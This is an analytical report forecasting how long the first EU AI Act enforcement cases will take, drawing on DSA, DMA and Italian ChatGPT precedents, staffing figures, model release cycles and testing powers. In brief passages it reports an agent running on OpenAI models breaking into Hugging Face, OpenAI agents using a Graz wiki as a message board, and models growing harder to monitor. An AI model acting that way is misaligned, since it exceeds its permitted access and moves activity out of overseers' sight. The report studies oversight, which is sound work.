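XNXX is missing because the Commission's list shows no request to it before its case opened. The eleven services with no case are the Amazon and Apple stores, five Google services, LinkedIn, Bing, Pinterest and Zalando.

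The survivorship problem is worst here. Judging by the five companies at the top of the table, the wait is about four months. The median for the 11 recipients that eventually faced a case is 348 days. Including the 11 that have never faced one raises the median to 1,007 days, because exactly half of the 22 recipients had a case by then.

That last figure exaggerates how long the Commission takes to open a case once it suspects a problem. On 18 January 2024 it sent requests to 17 services at once, and for eight of the 22 this was their first request. A request sent to nearly every service is little evidence that officials suspect any particular one. Without those eight, ten of the remaining 14 had a case, and the median is again 348 days. It therefore helps to know whether a first request was a routine circular or a response to a specific problem, including for the requests the AI Office sent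 in August 2026.

A specific problem can make the wait between a request and a case very short. The Commission opened the TikTok Lite case five days after its first request about the service, once TikTok had missed a 24-hour deadline to hand over its risk assessment, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. It opened the election case 18 days after a request sent in the week of the Romanian vote. Both times, the Commission already had an open case against TikTok and a recent event to investigate.

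The Commission opened the first five cases in the table by October 2024, and every company in a later case had waited at least 348 days. Part of this trend was inevitable, because no company could have waited 867 days in 2024. The Commission may also have started with the companies that worried it most and reached the others when it had time. If the AI Office does the same, the wait before its first case will be a poor guide to the wait before its fifth.

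### Apple, Meta and ChatGPT under other laws

Two other enforcement records offer a rough check on the DSA medians. One is from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest digital companies, which the Commission also enforces. On 25 March 2024, the Commission opened cases against Apple, over rules that stopped app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and against Meta, over making users pay or accept tracking for advertising. On 23 April 2025, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

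The other is the Italian data-protection authority's case about ChatGPT, one of the few finished cases in which a European regulator fined the developer of a general-purpose model. The authority issued an emergency order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023 and notified the company of the suspected violations on 29 January 2024. Its decision to fine OpenAI €15 million is dated 2 November 2024, but the authority didn't announce it until December.

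| Case | Days to preliminary findings or equivalent | Days to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, DMA | 91 | 394 |
| Meta, DMA | 98 | 394 |
| OpenAI, Italy | 305 | 583 |
| DSA median | 451 | 718 |

The DMA cases were far quicker, and the DMA's design probably explains much of the difference. Under the DMA, the Commission should try to decide within 12 months of opening a case, and neither the DSA nor the AI Act sets such a target. The DMA also consists largely of specific requirements, such as letting developers tell customers about other offers. Officials could check Apple's compliance with that requirement by reading its terms, without having to judge how carefully a company should have considered a risk.

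The two fines also have the same selection problem as the three DSA fines. The Commission opened investigations of Google on the same day in March 2024 as those two cases. If the €890 million fine announced in the summer of 2026 came from those investigations, as seems likely, Google's case took more than two years despite a 12-month target. The 394 days are better read as how fast the Commission can act when the rule is clear and it wants a result. An AI Act case about missing documents might come close to that.

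The Italian case is closer in subject. The authority dealt with a new kind of product that the company was changing quickly, and still reached a decision within 20 months. Its timing is very close to that of the Temu case, which took 270 days to reach findings and 574 to reach a fine. But a national authority applying an established law to one company had an easier job than the AI Office will have enforcing new duties. The questions were also mainly about personal data, age checks and what OpenAI had told its users, and few of them required testing what the model could do.

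The emergency order had a much faster effect than the fine. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and controls. The TikTok Lite case was similar.

A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so after three years the case had led to changes to the product but no penalty. The forecast leaves out appeals, so the annulment doesn't change the 583 days. But it does give the AI Office a reason to spend longer on its first decision than the Italian authority spent on this one.

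## Fewer firms and the staff to investigate them

Supervising fewer firms ought to help a regulator finish each case sooner if it leaves more staff for each firm, but the AI Office has no clear advantage over the DSA team in staff per firm.

### Counting the firms

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission's DSA list contained 28 live services from 23 legal providers. Google runs five of the services. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and Meta owns WhatsApp, so the services have at most 21 separate owners.

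Providers of models with systemic risk are harder to count. The best guide is the Code of Practice, which the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. Six prominent developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed it, and Meta has refused. Soares reported that X, presumably meaning xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. That makes roughly eight companies, though some of them may have no model above the threshold and some Chinese developers may have one.

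The lower tier is much larger. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received the AI Office's first requests for information. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the same number but dates the requests to 1 September, which seems to be the day the Commission confirmed them. Both articles come from minor outlets, so the number is less certain than the others here. About eight companies could face a case about safety testing, while 30 or more could face one about copyright policy.

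### Counting the staff

The DSA team supervising very large platforms grew from the equivalent of about 81 full-time staff in 2024 (European Commission, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)150*, 2025) to about 138 in 2025 (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). The target for 2026 is 270 (European Commission, *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation*, 2025). The platforms pay for this work through an annual fee, which raised €54.8 million for 2026.

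Hiring has been a bigger problem than money. In 2025 the Commission spent €15.7 million less than planned on the work the fee covers. About half of that came from lower staff spending, because recruits arrived late. Staff spending was 35% below plan in 2024 and 28% below in 2025. A similar shortfall in 2026 would leave the team with fewer than 200 people on average.

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, but only two of its six units supervise model providers. Soares reported 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. In a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen said most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

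The AI Office has also had trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported difficulty filling the posts of head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser. The Office advertised the adviser's job in late 2024 and was still recruiting in May 2025, according to Euronews (2025). By the end of July 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

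The table divides staff by firms.

| Team | Staff | Firms | Staff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, 2024 | 81 | 20 providers | 4.1 |
| DSA, 2025 | 138 | 19 providers | 7.3 |
| DSA, 2026 target | 270 | 23 providers | 11.7 |
| AI Office, safety unit only | 38 | 8 companies | 4.8 |
| AI Office, both units | 72 | 8 companies | 9.0 |
| AI Office, both units | 72 | 30 providers | 2.4 |
| AI Office, both units with the proposed posts | 110 | 8 companies | 13.8 |

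The AI Office has about as many staff per firm as the DSA team has had since 2025 if only the providers of the most capable models are counted, but far fewer if all model providers are. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the present number.

The proposed posts may not help the first case much. The European Commission's *MAKE A DIFFERENCE* (2026), an advertisement for a legal officer in the compliance unit, offers a one-year contract, renewable for up to six years in total, with nine months' probation. If new recruits are hired on similar terms during 2027, existing staff will do most of the early work on any case that opens in the next few months.

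### What the ratio leaves out

The figure of nine staff per company is probably too high. The legal officer in the advertisement would work on guidelines, codes of practice and secondary legislation as well as investigations. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that has urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, which would be between four and five per company. The DSA figures also include people who don't work on cases, such as those who run databases or support the Board, but cover only time spent supervising very large platforms.

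The AI Office's responsibilities are also growing. Under the 2026 amendments, it supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. It was still working out how to do some of this in October 2026, when *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described draft procedural rules covering platform and model operators. The same 72 people may have to handle complaints about chatbots while they investigate a model.

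Some of the work happens outside both teams. The AI Office and most DSA staff belong to the same department, DG CONNECT, so the same senior managers have to divide their time between decisions under both laws. The Commission's Legal Service also reviews draft decisions under both laws and defends them in court. Of the 131 people the Commission recruited for DSA work in 2024 and 2025, only one joined the Legal Service. If legal review is holding up a decision, hiring more investigators won't speed it up.

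### Did more cases mean slower cases?

If a heavy caseload slows enforcement, DSA cases that opened when officials were already busy should have taken longer to reach preliminary findings. The table leaves out TikTok Lite, which settled without findings, and Booking.com, which is too recent.

| Case | Other cases open at the start | Days to first findings |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 207 |
| TikTok | 1 | 451 |
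| AliExpress | 2 | 461 |
| Meta | 4 | 542 |
| Meta on minors | 5 | 713 |
| Temu | 5 | 270 |
| TikTok on elections | 6 | 719+ |
| Four pornography sites | 7 | 303 |
| X on Grok | 11 | 314+ |
| Shein | 12 | 292+ |
| Snapchat | 13 | 255+ |

In the first five rows, each case took longer than the one before. But the Commission then reached findings on Temu and the pornography sites within ten months, although it had more cases open. This may be because extra staff arrived in 2025, or because officials could collect the evidence in those cases without the companies' help. The Commission may also have opened the X case first because it was the strongest, in which case X's 207 days would be weak evidence of how caseload affects speed.

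The Commission's own totals are too inconsistent to help. In its annual reports, it counted ten proceedings by the end of 2024 and 19 by the end of 2025, but only four new ones in between. It presumably changed what it counts as a case.

Still, the record is some evidence that a case's early stages go faster when no other cases are open, though this doesn't guarantee a quick ending. In the 511 days between the findings against X and its fine, the number of open DSA cases rose from six to 11. The first AI Act case could also slow down in its later stages if the AI Office opens several more soon afterwards.

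At the end of 2025 the DSA team had between 12 and 13 staff for each open case. The AI Office's two units could match that ratio with five cases open, if everyone worked on cases. With only one or two open, they could assign many more staff to each, which is the best reason to expect that having fewer firms to oversee will speed up cases somewhat.

### Familiar companies and a shared Code

Officials who deal with the same few companies all year should know whom to ask and what the answers mean. Judging by the DSA cases, this familiarity speeds up the opening of a case more than the investigation. The Commission opened the TikTok Lite and election cases less than three weeks after requesting information from TikTok. But it has opened four cases against companies it was already investigating (those two, Meta on minors and Grok), and none has produced quick findings.

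The Code of Practice gives officials a common standard for comparing companies, which the DSA team lacked at the start. If seven companies describe how they test for cyberattack risks and one gives much less detail, officials know which company to examine. But the Code is voluntary, so the Commission would still have to prove that a company departing from it had breached the Act.

The Code also helps officials least with the companies likely to receive the most scrutiny. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for information. Meta is the obvious target because it did not sign, but that also means officials have no commitments under the Code to hold it to.

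Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the AI Office was expected to begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. The Office could then open several cases together, as the Commission did with the pornography sites, and do much of the legal work once. It could just as well respond to shared problems with another round of dialogue.

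### Precedents, lawyers and informal talks

With so few companies, a decision about one will matter to all the others. Google and Anthropic would learn what the Commission expects of them from a ruling on what counts as adequate testing by OpenAI, so the Commission has a strong reason to get the first ruling right. No court has yet interpreted these duties. The DSA team began in the same position, so the base rate already includes much of the delay this causes. But the DSA team had enough firms to work on similar cases in parallel, as it did with Temu and AliExpress, while the AI Office may have to wait longer for a second case on the same duty.

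The companies can also afford to fight enforcement. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. Google's appeals in its shopping case lasted more than seven years. Platforms had 11 court challenges to the DSA fee pending in March 2026, up from five a year earlier. But DSA cases already include ones against X, Meta and TikTok, so the defendants' wealth is no reason to expect AI Act cases to be slower than DSA cases.

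Informal talks are a bigger difference. An office can talk regularly with eight companies much more easily than with 23, and it may keep talking when the DSA team would have opened a case. In September 2026 the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). But talks don't always replace formal action. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office sent both companies formal requests after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

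This preference should mainly delay the opening of cases and reduce their number. It could make cases shorter, because the AI Office would start with more evidence, or longer, because the companies involved would be those that had already refused to give way.

### ChatGPT under two laws

In August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function each month. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission will then be able to pursue OpenAI under the AI Act for how it builds and tests its models, and under the DSA for the risks of ChatGPT as a service.

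It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. People often use the chatbot without searching the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is not yet clear whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess it anyway, as a "related system" of the search engine. X could raise a similar dispute over Grok, so a decision in that case might also settle part of the question for OpenAI.

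For some complaints, the Commission will find the DSA more attractive than the AI Act. If ChatGPT gave voters false information or harmed children's mental health, the Commission could use the DSA's larger team, a procedure it has already tested and a maximum fine of 6% of turnover instead of 3%. Such a case would not count as an AI Act case, so the designation slightly lowers the chance that the first AI Act case will be against OpenAI.

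The DSA is a poor substitute for the AI Act when the danger comes from the model itself. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face. The break-in had little to do with ChatGPT's search function, and only the AI Act deals directly with how OpenAI controls its models. Anthropic and Mistral have no service on the DSA list.

When more than one law covers a problem, officials could also lose time deciding who should act. Zenner and Koomen report that the AI Office and the teams enforcing the DSA and the Digital Markets Act have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes.

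### The size of the adjustment

The small number of firms justifies shortening the expected time from opening a case to preliminary findings by about 10%, from the DSA median of 451 days to about 406. The main reason is that the AI Office can put many of its staff on a first case if it has few others. The adjustment is small because the Office has no clear advantage in staff per firm and the DSA evidence on caseload is mixed. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 25% reduction to a 10% increase.

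The wait between findings and a binding outcome needs no adjustment for caseload, because it depends more on legal review and the company's resistance. The 718-day median to a first binding outcome therefore falls by the same 45 days, to about 673 days, or 22 months. If the AI Office has more than five cases open at once, the forecast should go back to the unadjusted figures.

The first case should take longer to open, because the Office prefers dialogue and can leave some complaints about ChatGPT to the DSA team. To allow for this, a forecaster could reasonably take a tenth off the estimated chance that a case will have opened by any given date, for example lowering it from 50% to 45%.

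## Technical evidence and fast model releases

The estimate of 406 days from opening to preliminary findings is for an average case. AI Act breaches differ widely in the proof they need, and a breach that officials can prove from a single letter should take less time than one they can prove only by testing a model. Companies will also keep replacing their models while officials investigate.

### What officials would have to prove

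A missing document is the easiest breach to prove. Anyone can check whether a provider has published its training summary, and the AI Office can request unpublished documents. According to Mätzler, the Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their heavier duties in its first formal requests, in August 2026.

Cornelißen points out that the Commission can fine a provider for giving it a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. A false answer is harder to prove than a refusal because officials need something to compare it with, perhaps a document sent through the confidential whistleblower tool the Commission has launched.

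Much of this advantage disappears when the dispute is about quality. The training summary must be "sufficiently detailed", and people can disagree about whether it is. TikTok already had an advertising archive when the Commission opened its case, but officials still took 451 days to issue findings that it was inadequate.

To show that a company reported an incident late, officials need to know when the report arrived and when the company learned of the incident. They have the first date, but the second may be in the company's internal messages. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but it would not say when. Cornelißen relays a claim by The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Even with both dates, officials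 and the company could disagree about whether the report was late, because the law requires only that it be filed "without undue delay".

Showing that a risk assessment is inadequate takes expert judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that safety work involves taking positions on what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers make these choices by their own criteria and don't have to disclose them as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Until something like it exists, officials will have to work out what a competent provider would have done before they can say that a particular provider did less.

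The hardest cases will depend on what a model can do. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks from dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't forbid the capabilities themselves. A test showing that a model can help an amateur carry out a cyberattack would therefore be evidence that the company's assessment was wrong or its safeguards too weak. Unsafe chargers served as the same kind of evidence in the Temu case, but a model is much harder to test than a charger.

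The table ranks the likely breaches from quickest to slowest to prove. A plus sign again marks a case without findings by 6 December 2026.

| Breach | Main evidence | Nearest precedents, with days to preliminary findings |
|---|---|---|
| Refused information or missing document | The request and the reply | Apple and Meta under the DMA, 91 and 98; X's first case, 207; TikTok's archive, 451 |
| Late incident report | Messages showing when the company knew | Grok, partly about an assessment X allegedly never sent, 314+ |
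| Poor risk assessment | The assessment itself, judged by experts | Temu, 270; AliExpress, 461 |
| Safeguards too weak for what the model can do | Tests of the model | Meta on minors, 713; TikTok on elections, 719+ |

The order is based on reasoning as much as on data. In the DSA record, transparency matters reached findings only about a month sooner on average than the risk assessments of Temu and AliExpress. Paperwork breaches can also be slow to establish. In the Grok case, the Commission has had more than ten months to determine whether X sent a document. The pornography sites, however, received findings after only 303 days, even though their safeguards were also at issue. The last row is the least certain because no DSA case has required anything like a test for dangerous capabilities.

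### How the Commission gets access to a model

If the Commission wants to test a model, it adopts a decision telling the provider what access to give, by what technical means and by what date. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the possibilities in Article 2:

- an application programming interface (API), the connection through which customers' software normally uses the model;
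- the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which allow testers to run the model themselves or retrain it;
- the source code and the computers that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using it.

API access may be enough to find out whether ordinary users can get dangerous help. The weights matter more if officials want to know what a thief could do with the model after removing its safeguards. The decision can also specify how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. Without these requirements, a provider could grant access but make a large set of tests impractically slow.

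The Commission can make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A provider that could read the testers' questions might prepare its defence in advance or adjust the model to pass.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under Article 4, it can choose them through an open call, a standing list drawn from such a call, ordinary EU procurement, or direct appointment from the scientific panel. Article 3 requires it to consider each expert's ties to AI companies, including contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Article 3 doesn't automatically exclude experts with such contracts, which is helpful because the people best qualified to test these models are likely to have worked for the companies that make them.

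The March 2026 draft already mentioned all levels of access that the provider gives its employees. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this standard would vary from one provider to another (PPC Land, 2026). It wanted access limited to what was necessary and proportionate, and a way to contest the terms before having to comply. The final text requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, but it keeps employee-level access and contains no procedure for contesting the terms first, so a provider would have to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the decision.

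### What EU bodies have tested so far

The Commission has not yet used these powers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is doing the best-known European testing of advanced models. On 10 September 2026, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with unusual hacking abilities. The agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

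Anthropic gave ENISA this access by agreement. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the negotiations at five months. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, only three months before ENISA got it, so the negotiations presumably began over an earlier version. Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier, and by the time ENISA could use Mythos 5 there was already a version 5.1, which remained closed to the agency (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026)).

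ENISA's work is useful practice, but in a case officials would have to show that the provider's assessment or safeguards fell short of its legal duties, using tests that the company's lawyers and engineers will challenge. ENISA's work also covers only one of the dangers the Act addresses.

The AI Office has hired contractors to help it assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) describes a three-year contract under which FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, and its partners will build threat models and benchmarks and assess advanced models. The partners include SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI. The contract is one of six lots in a tender that also covers cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to the tender notice, reproduced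 in lrvalstybe.lt's *Belgija*, the contractors are to help the Office monitor compliance and assess models' risks.

The scientific panel is at an earlier stage. Its 60 members started work in June 2026, and at their second regular meeting, on 23 November, they were still scoping their first projects on evaluations and the main categories of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. So far, they have contributed to enforcement by suggesting questions for the companies.

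Some campaigners think this is far too little. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They have a point, because an office that can't repeat a company's tests can still punish poor paperwork but will struggle to challenge a polished assessment that is wrong.

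### Where delay can enter

Finding testers could take longer than any other step. The Commission had opened its €9 million tender by 2 May 2025, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025), and FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February 2026, so about nine months passed before the contractor could start. A new tender in the middle of a case might delay the case by most of that time. The Commission should avoid this delay for risks that its existing contracts cover, and it could appoint a panel member directly, perhaps within weeks.

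The provider can then submit reasoned observations objecting to an expert's independence or qualifications, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection proves clearly right. SaferAI is an obvious expert to challenge because it has urged the Commission to use its powers early. The objection would be weak, since Article 3 lists ties to AI companies and doesn't mention opinions about enforcement, but officials would still have to answer it carefully in a first case.

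Security is a more serious problem. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check that they can protect confidential information. If the evaluation involves the model's weights, criminals could get a dangerous model through a leak, and the AI Office would be responsible for the kind of harm it exists to prevent. Testing on the provider's own machines avoids moving the weights, but it makes it easier for the provider to watch and requires agreement on the arrangements.

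Disputes over access are the one cause of delay for which there is some evidence. A formal decision should work faster than the talks over Mythos 5 because it sets a deadline and a refusal can lead to a fine. ENISA got access 39 days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, so those powers may have helped, though Anthropic had promised access well before then. A provider can still ask for more time or give access that testers find inadequate, and either would add weeks.

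The method of testing is also unsettled. On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long such evaluations should last, what the evaluators should see and how to resolve disputes about scope. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed going further and putting EU safety teams inside the companies. The Office doesn't need to settle any of this before testing a model through an API, but a company facing the first evaluation would notice that the Office was still asking how evaluations should work.

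The results may also be open to dispute. If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, someone more skilled might still succeed, and if they do get it, the provider can say their method was unrealistic. According to Uuk, the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

An evaluation might take four months if testers are already under contract and the provider cooperates: one month for the appointment, one for access, and two for the tests and report. It would take 15 months with a new tender, a three-month dispute over access and three months of testing. These testing times are guesses, since nobody has carried out an evaluation under the Act. Other parts of the investigation could continue during the evaluation, so adding about 200 days to a case that depends on testing seems reasonable.

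### How quickly the models change

Anthropic has issued at least eight flagship models since 18 December 2024, or about one every three months. That period, counted to 6 December 2026, is 718 days, the length of the X case. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists one of the models, Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 were all out by the end of July 2026, when GitHub (2026) listed them in a notice about its coding assistant. The other two are Mythos 5 and 5.1.

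OpenAI released at least four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. It launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), so the first three came out within about four months. Both totals are minimums and leave out smaller models.

Developers also retire old models quickly. In the table, the Claude models' ages are counted from the dates in their version names, which can be a few days before release.

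| Model | Issued | Withdrawn | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 365 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 397 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 days |
| GPT-5, in ChatGPT | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | About 6 months |
| GPT-5.1, in ChatGPT | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | About 4 months |

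Anthropic gave developers about two months' notice before withdrawing Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. It announced the retirement of Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026, about a year after launching it.

Removing a model from ChatGPT withdraws it only partially. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-5.1 would remain available through the API, where other companies can build products on it. OpenAI tends to give more notice before it shuts down models in the API. On 2 June 2026, it told developers that several image models would shut down on 1 December, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

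The table has the same fault as a median of completed fines, because it includes only models that have already been retired. Some models last much longer, such as Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku, which lasted 774 days, longer than the X case.

A typical flagship model will probably be retired before its case ends. If the Commission had opened a case about Sonnet 4.5 on the day Anthropic released it, the 406-day estimate would have put preliminary findings three weeks before the model's retirement and a binding outcome eight months after it. Real cases open later. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 avoided enforcement entirely because Anthropic withdrew them before the Commission could fine anyone. Both predate August 2025, so Anthropic had until August 2027 to bring them into line with the AI Act.

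### When the model in the case file is gone

A provider can still be fined after it withdraws a model from sale. Nothing in the regulation makes the five-year period for imposing a fine depend on the model still being on sale, and the Stripchat case is a precedent for continuing proceedings.

Providers might contest how far back the Commission can go when it fines them, because their duties took effect a year before its power to fine. Sonnet 4.5 was in service for only 120 days after that power began on 2 August 2026. A fine for a breach that continued into those 120 days would be much less open to challenge than a fine for one that ended earlier.

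Orders are more vulnerable to fast releases. Recalling a model achieves nothing if the company has already switched it off. The power to demand safeguards depends on an evaluation, so officials might have to evaluate the replacement model before demanding safeguards for it. By then, the next model might be three months away.

Evidence can also be lost when a company retires a model. Documents about the model remain useful, and the Act requires the EU representatives of foreign providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after a model's launch. But tests need a working model. The Commission could probably request access to a retired model that the company had kept, but the implementing regulation doesn't oblige anyone to keep one in working order. An investigator who expects to need tests should therefore run them early.

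The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training, as the same model. Several versions of Opus could therefore be one model in law despite their different names, and an order might cover all of them. Outsiders usually can't tell which versions share a run, but the AI Office can ask the provider for this information.

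The Commission can avoid much of the problem by investigating how a company handles safety. If a provider stops testing for cyberattack risks too early on four models in a row, retiring the first doesn't answer the complaint, and the later three add evidence for it. The findings on Meta's scam advertisements took this form, relying on four annual risk assessments. A provider could respond that it has since rewritten its procedures, as Temu did, which may reduce a fine but doesn't undo the breach.

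Frequent releases also give the Commission some leverage. A company about to launch a model has more to lose from a public dispute than one defending a product it plans to retire, and the launch gives it a chance to add a safeguard without admitting fault. However, the AI Act doesn't require approval before a launch, so officials can't stop one by withholding approval. They would need a credible threat of interim measures, which seems to have worked only in the TikTok Lite case.

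Commitments suit fast-changing products better than fines do, because a company can make promises about models it hasn't built yet. TikTok set a small precedent when it withdrew a rewards programme and promised not to launch another to get round the withdrawal. An AI provider could agree to run a particular test before each major release. Such a promise is hard to draft because it must still make sense after several generations of models, without being as vague as the Commission found AliExpress's commitments.

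Companies investigated under the DSA, such as X and Temu, also changed their services during their cases. The lengths of DSA cases therefore already include some of the delay that such changes cause, and adding a separate delay for every new model would count part of it twice. Replacing a whole model is a bigger change than altering a feature, but the difference matters little in a case about the company's procedures.

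### The adjustment for each type of breach

After allowing for the smaller number of firms, the estimates are 406 days to preliminary findings and 673 days to a first binding outcome. The adjustments below start from these figures and apply mainly to the investigation, so the time between the preliminary findings and the binding outcome stays the same.

| Breach | Adjustment | Preliminary findings | First binding outcome |
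|---|---|---|---|
| Refused information or missing document | 200 days less | Day 206, about 7 months | Day 473, about 16 months |
| Late incident report | 100 days less | Day 306, about 10 months | Day 573, about 19 months |
| Poor risk assessment, proved from documents | None | Day 406, about 13 months | Day 673, about 22 months |
| Weak safeguards, proved by testing | 200 days more | Day 606, about 20 months | Day 873, about 29 months |

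The figures are central guesses with wide margins of error. A missing-document case could reach findings in three months, as the DMA cases did, or in 15, as the TikTok archive case did. It may also never open, because the provider can usually end the matter by sending the document. A company that lets the dispute become a formal case is probably determined to fight, which is a reason not to cut the estimate further.

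If one case covers several breaches, the forecast for the first findings should use the breach that is quickest to prove, since the Commission can issue findings in parts. If the AI Office tests a model before opening proceedings, as the law allows, the extra 200 days should be added to the time before the case opens. The case itself would then take about as long as one proved from documents.

These durations don't need adjusting for new releases, because the lost evidence and repeated work roughly offset the extra leverage. But new releases do make commitments more likely as the first binding outcome in AI Act cases about systemic risk. The DSA record is split roughly evenly between commitments and fines, while 60% commitments and 40% fines is a better estimate for these cases. This estimate doesn't apply to cases about missing documents or copyright policies, which providers can't settle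 with commitments.

AI providers may change their conduct sooner than platforms did under the DSA. X had to rebuild an archive and its procedures for researchers, whereas an AI provider can add a stronger safeguard to its next model, perhaps three months away. The provider could easily release that model before the Commission issues preliminary findings, and the Commission might then spend another year or more establishing that the old model should have had the safeguard.

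## Pressure from the United States

Most of the companies that could face an AI Act case about systemic risk are American, and since early 2025 the US government has treated EU digital rules as a trade dispute. DSA cases against American companies have also taken longer than those against Chinese-owned ones. The Commission says its enforcement is independent of trade talks.

### What the US government has done

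Most of the threats rely on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. As Superville and Binkley explained in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026), it allows the president to impose import taxes and other sanctions on countries with "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" trade practices. US officials have threatened or announced such an investigation over digital rules at least five times:

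- On 5 September 2025 Trump threatened one after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.
- On 16 December 2025, eleven days after the X fine, the office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), Jamieson Greer, threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reported that the government was preparing an investigation.
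- On 20 February 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency law, Greer announced several Section 301 investigations. RegFollower listed discrimination against American technology companies among the subjects.
- In April 2026 Greer told a House committee that some actions were "in draft" but that he wanted results more than tariffs. The Korea Times (2026) reported that he gave France as an example, because it had held off on raising its digital services tax to 6%.
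- On 24 July 2026, the day after the Commission fined Google €890 million, Trump published what he called formal notice of an immediate investigation. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed".

A group of US lawmakers had urged Trump in a letter to open a trade investigation into both the DSA and the DMA, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

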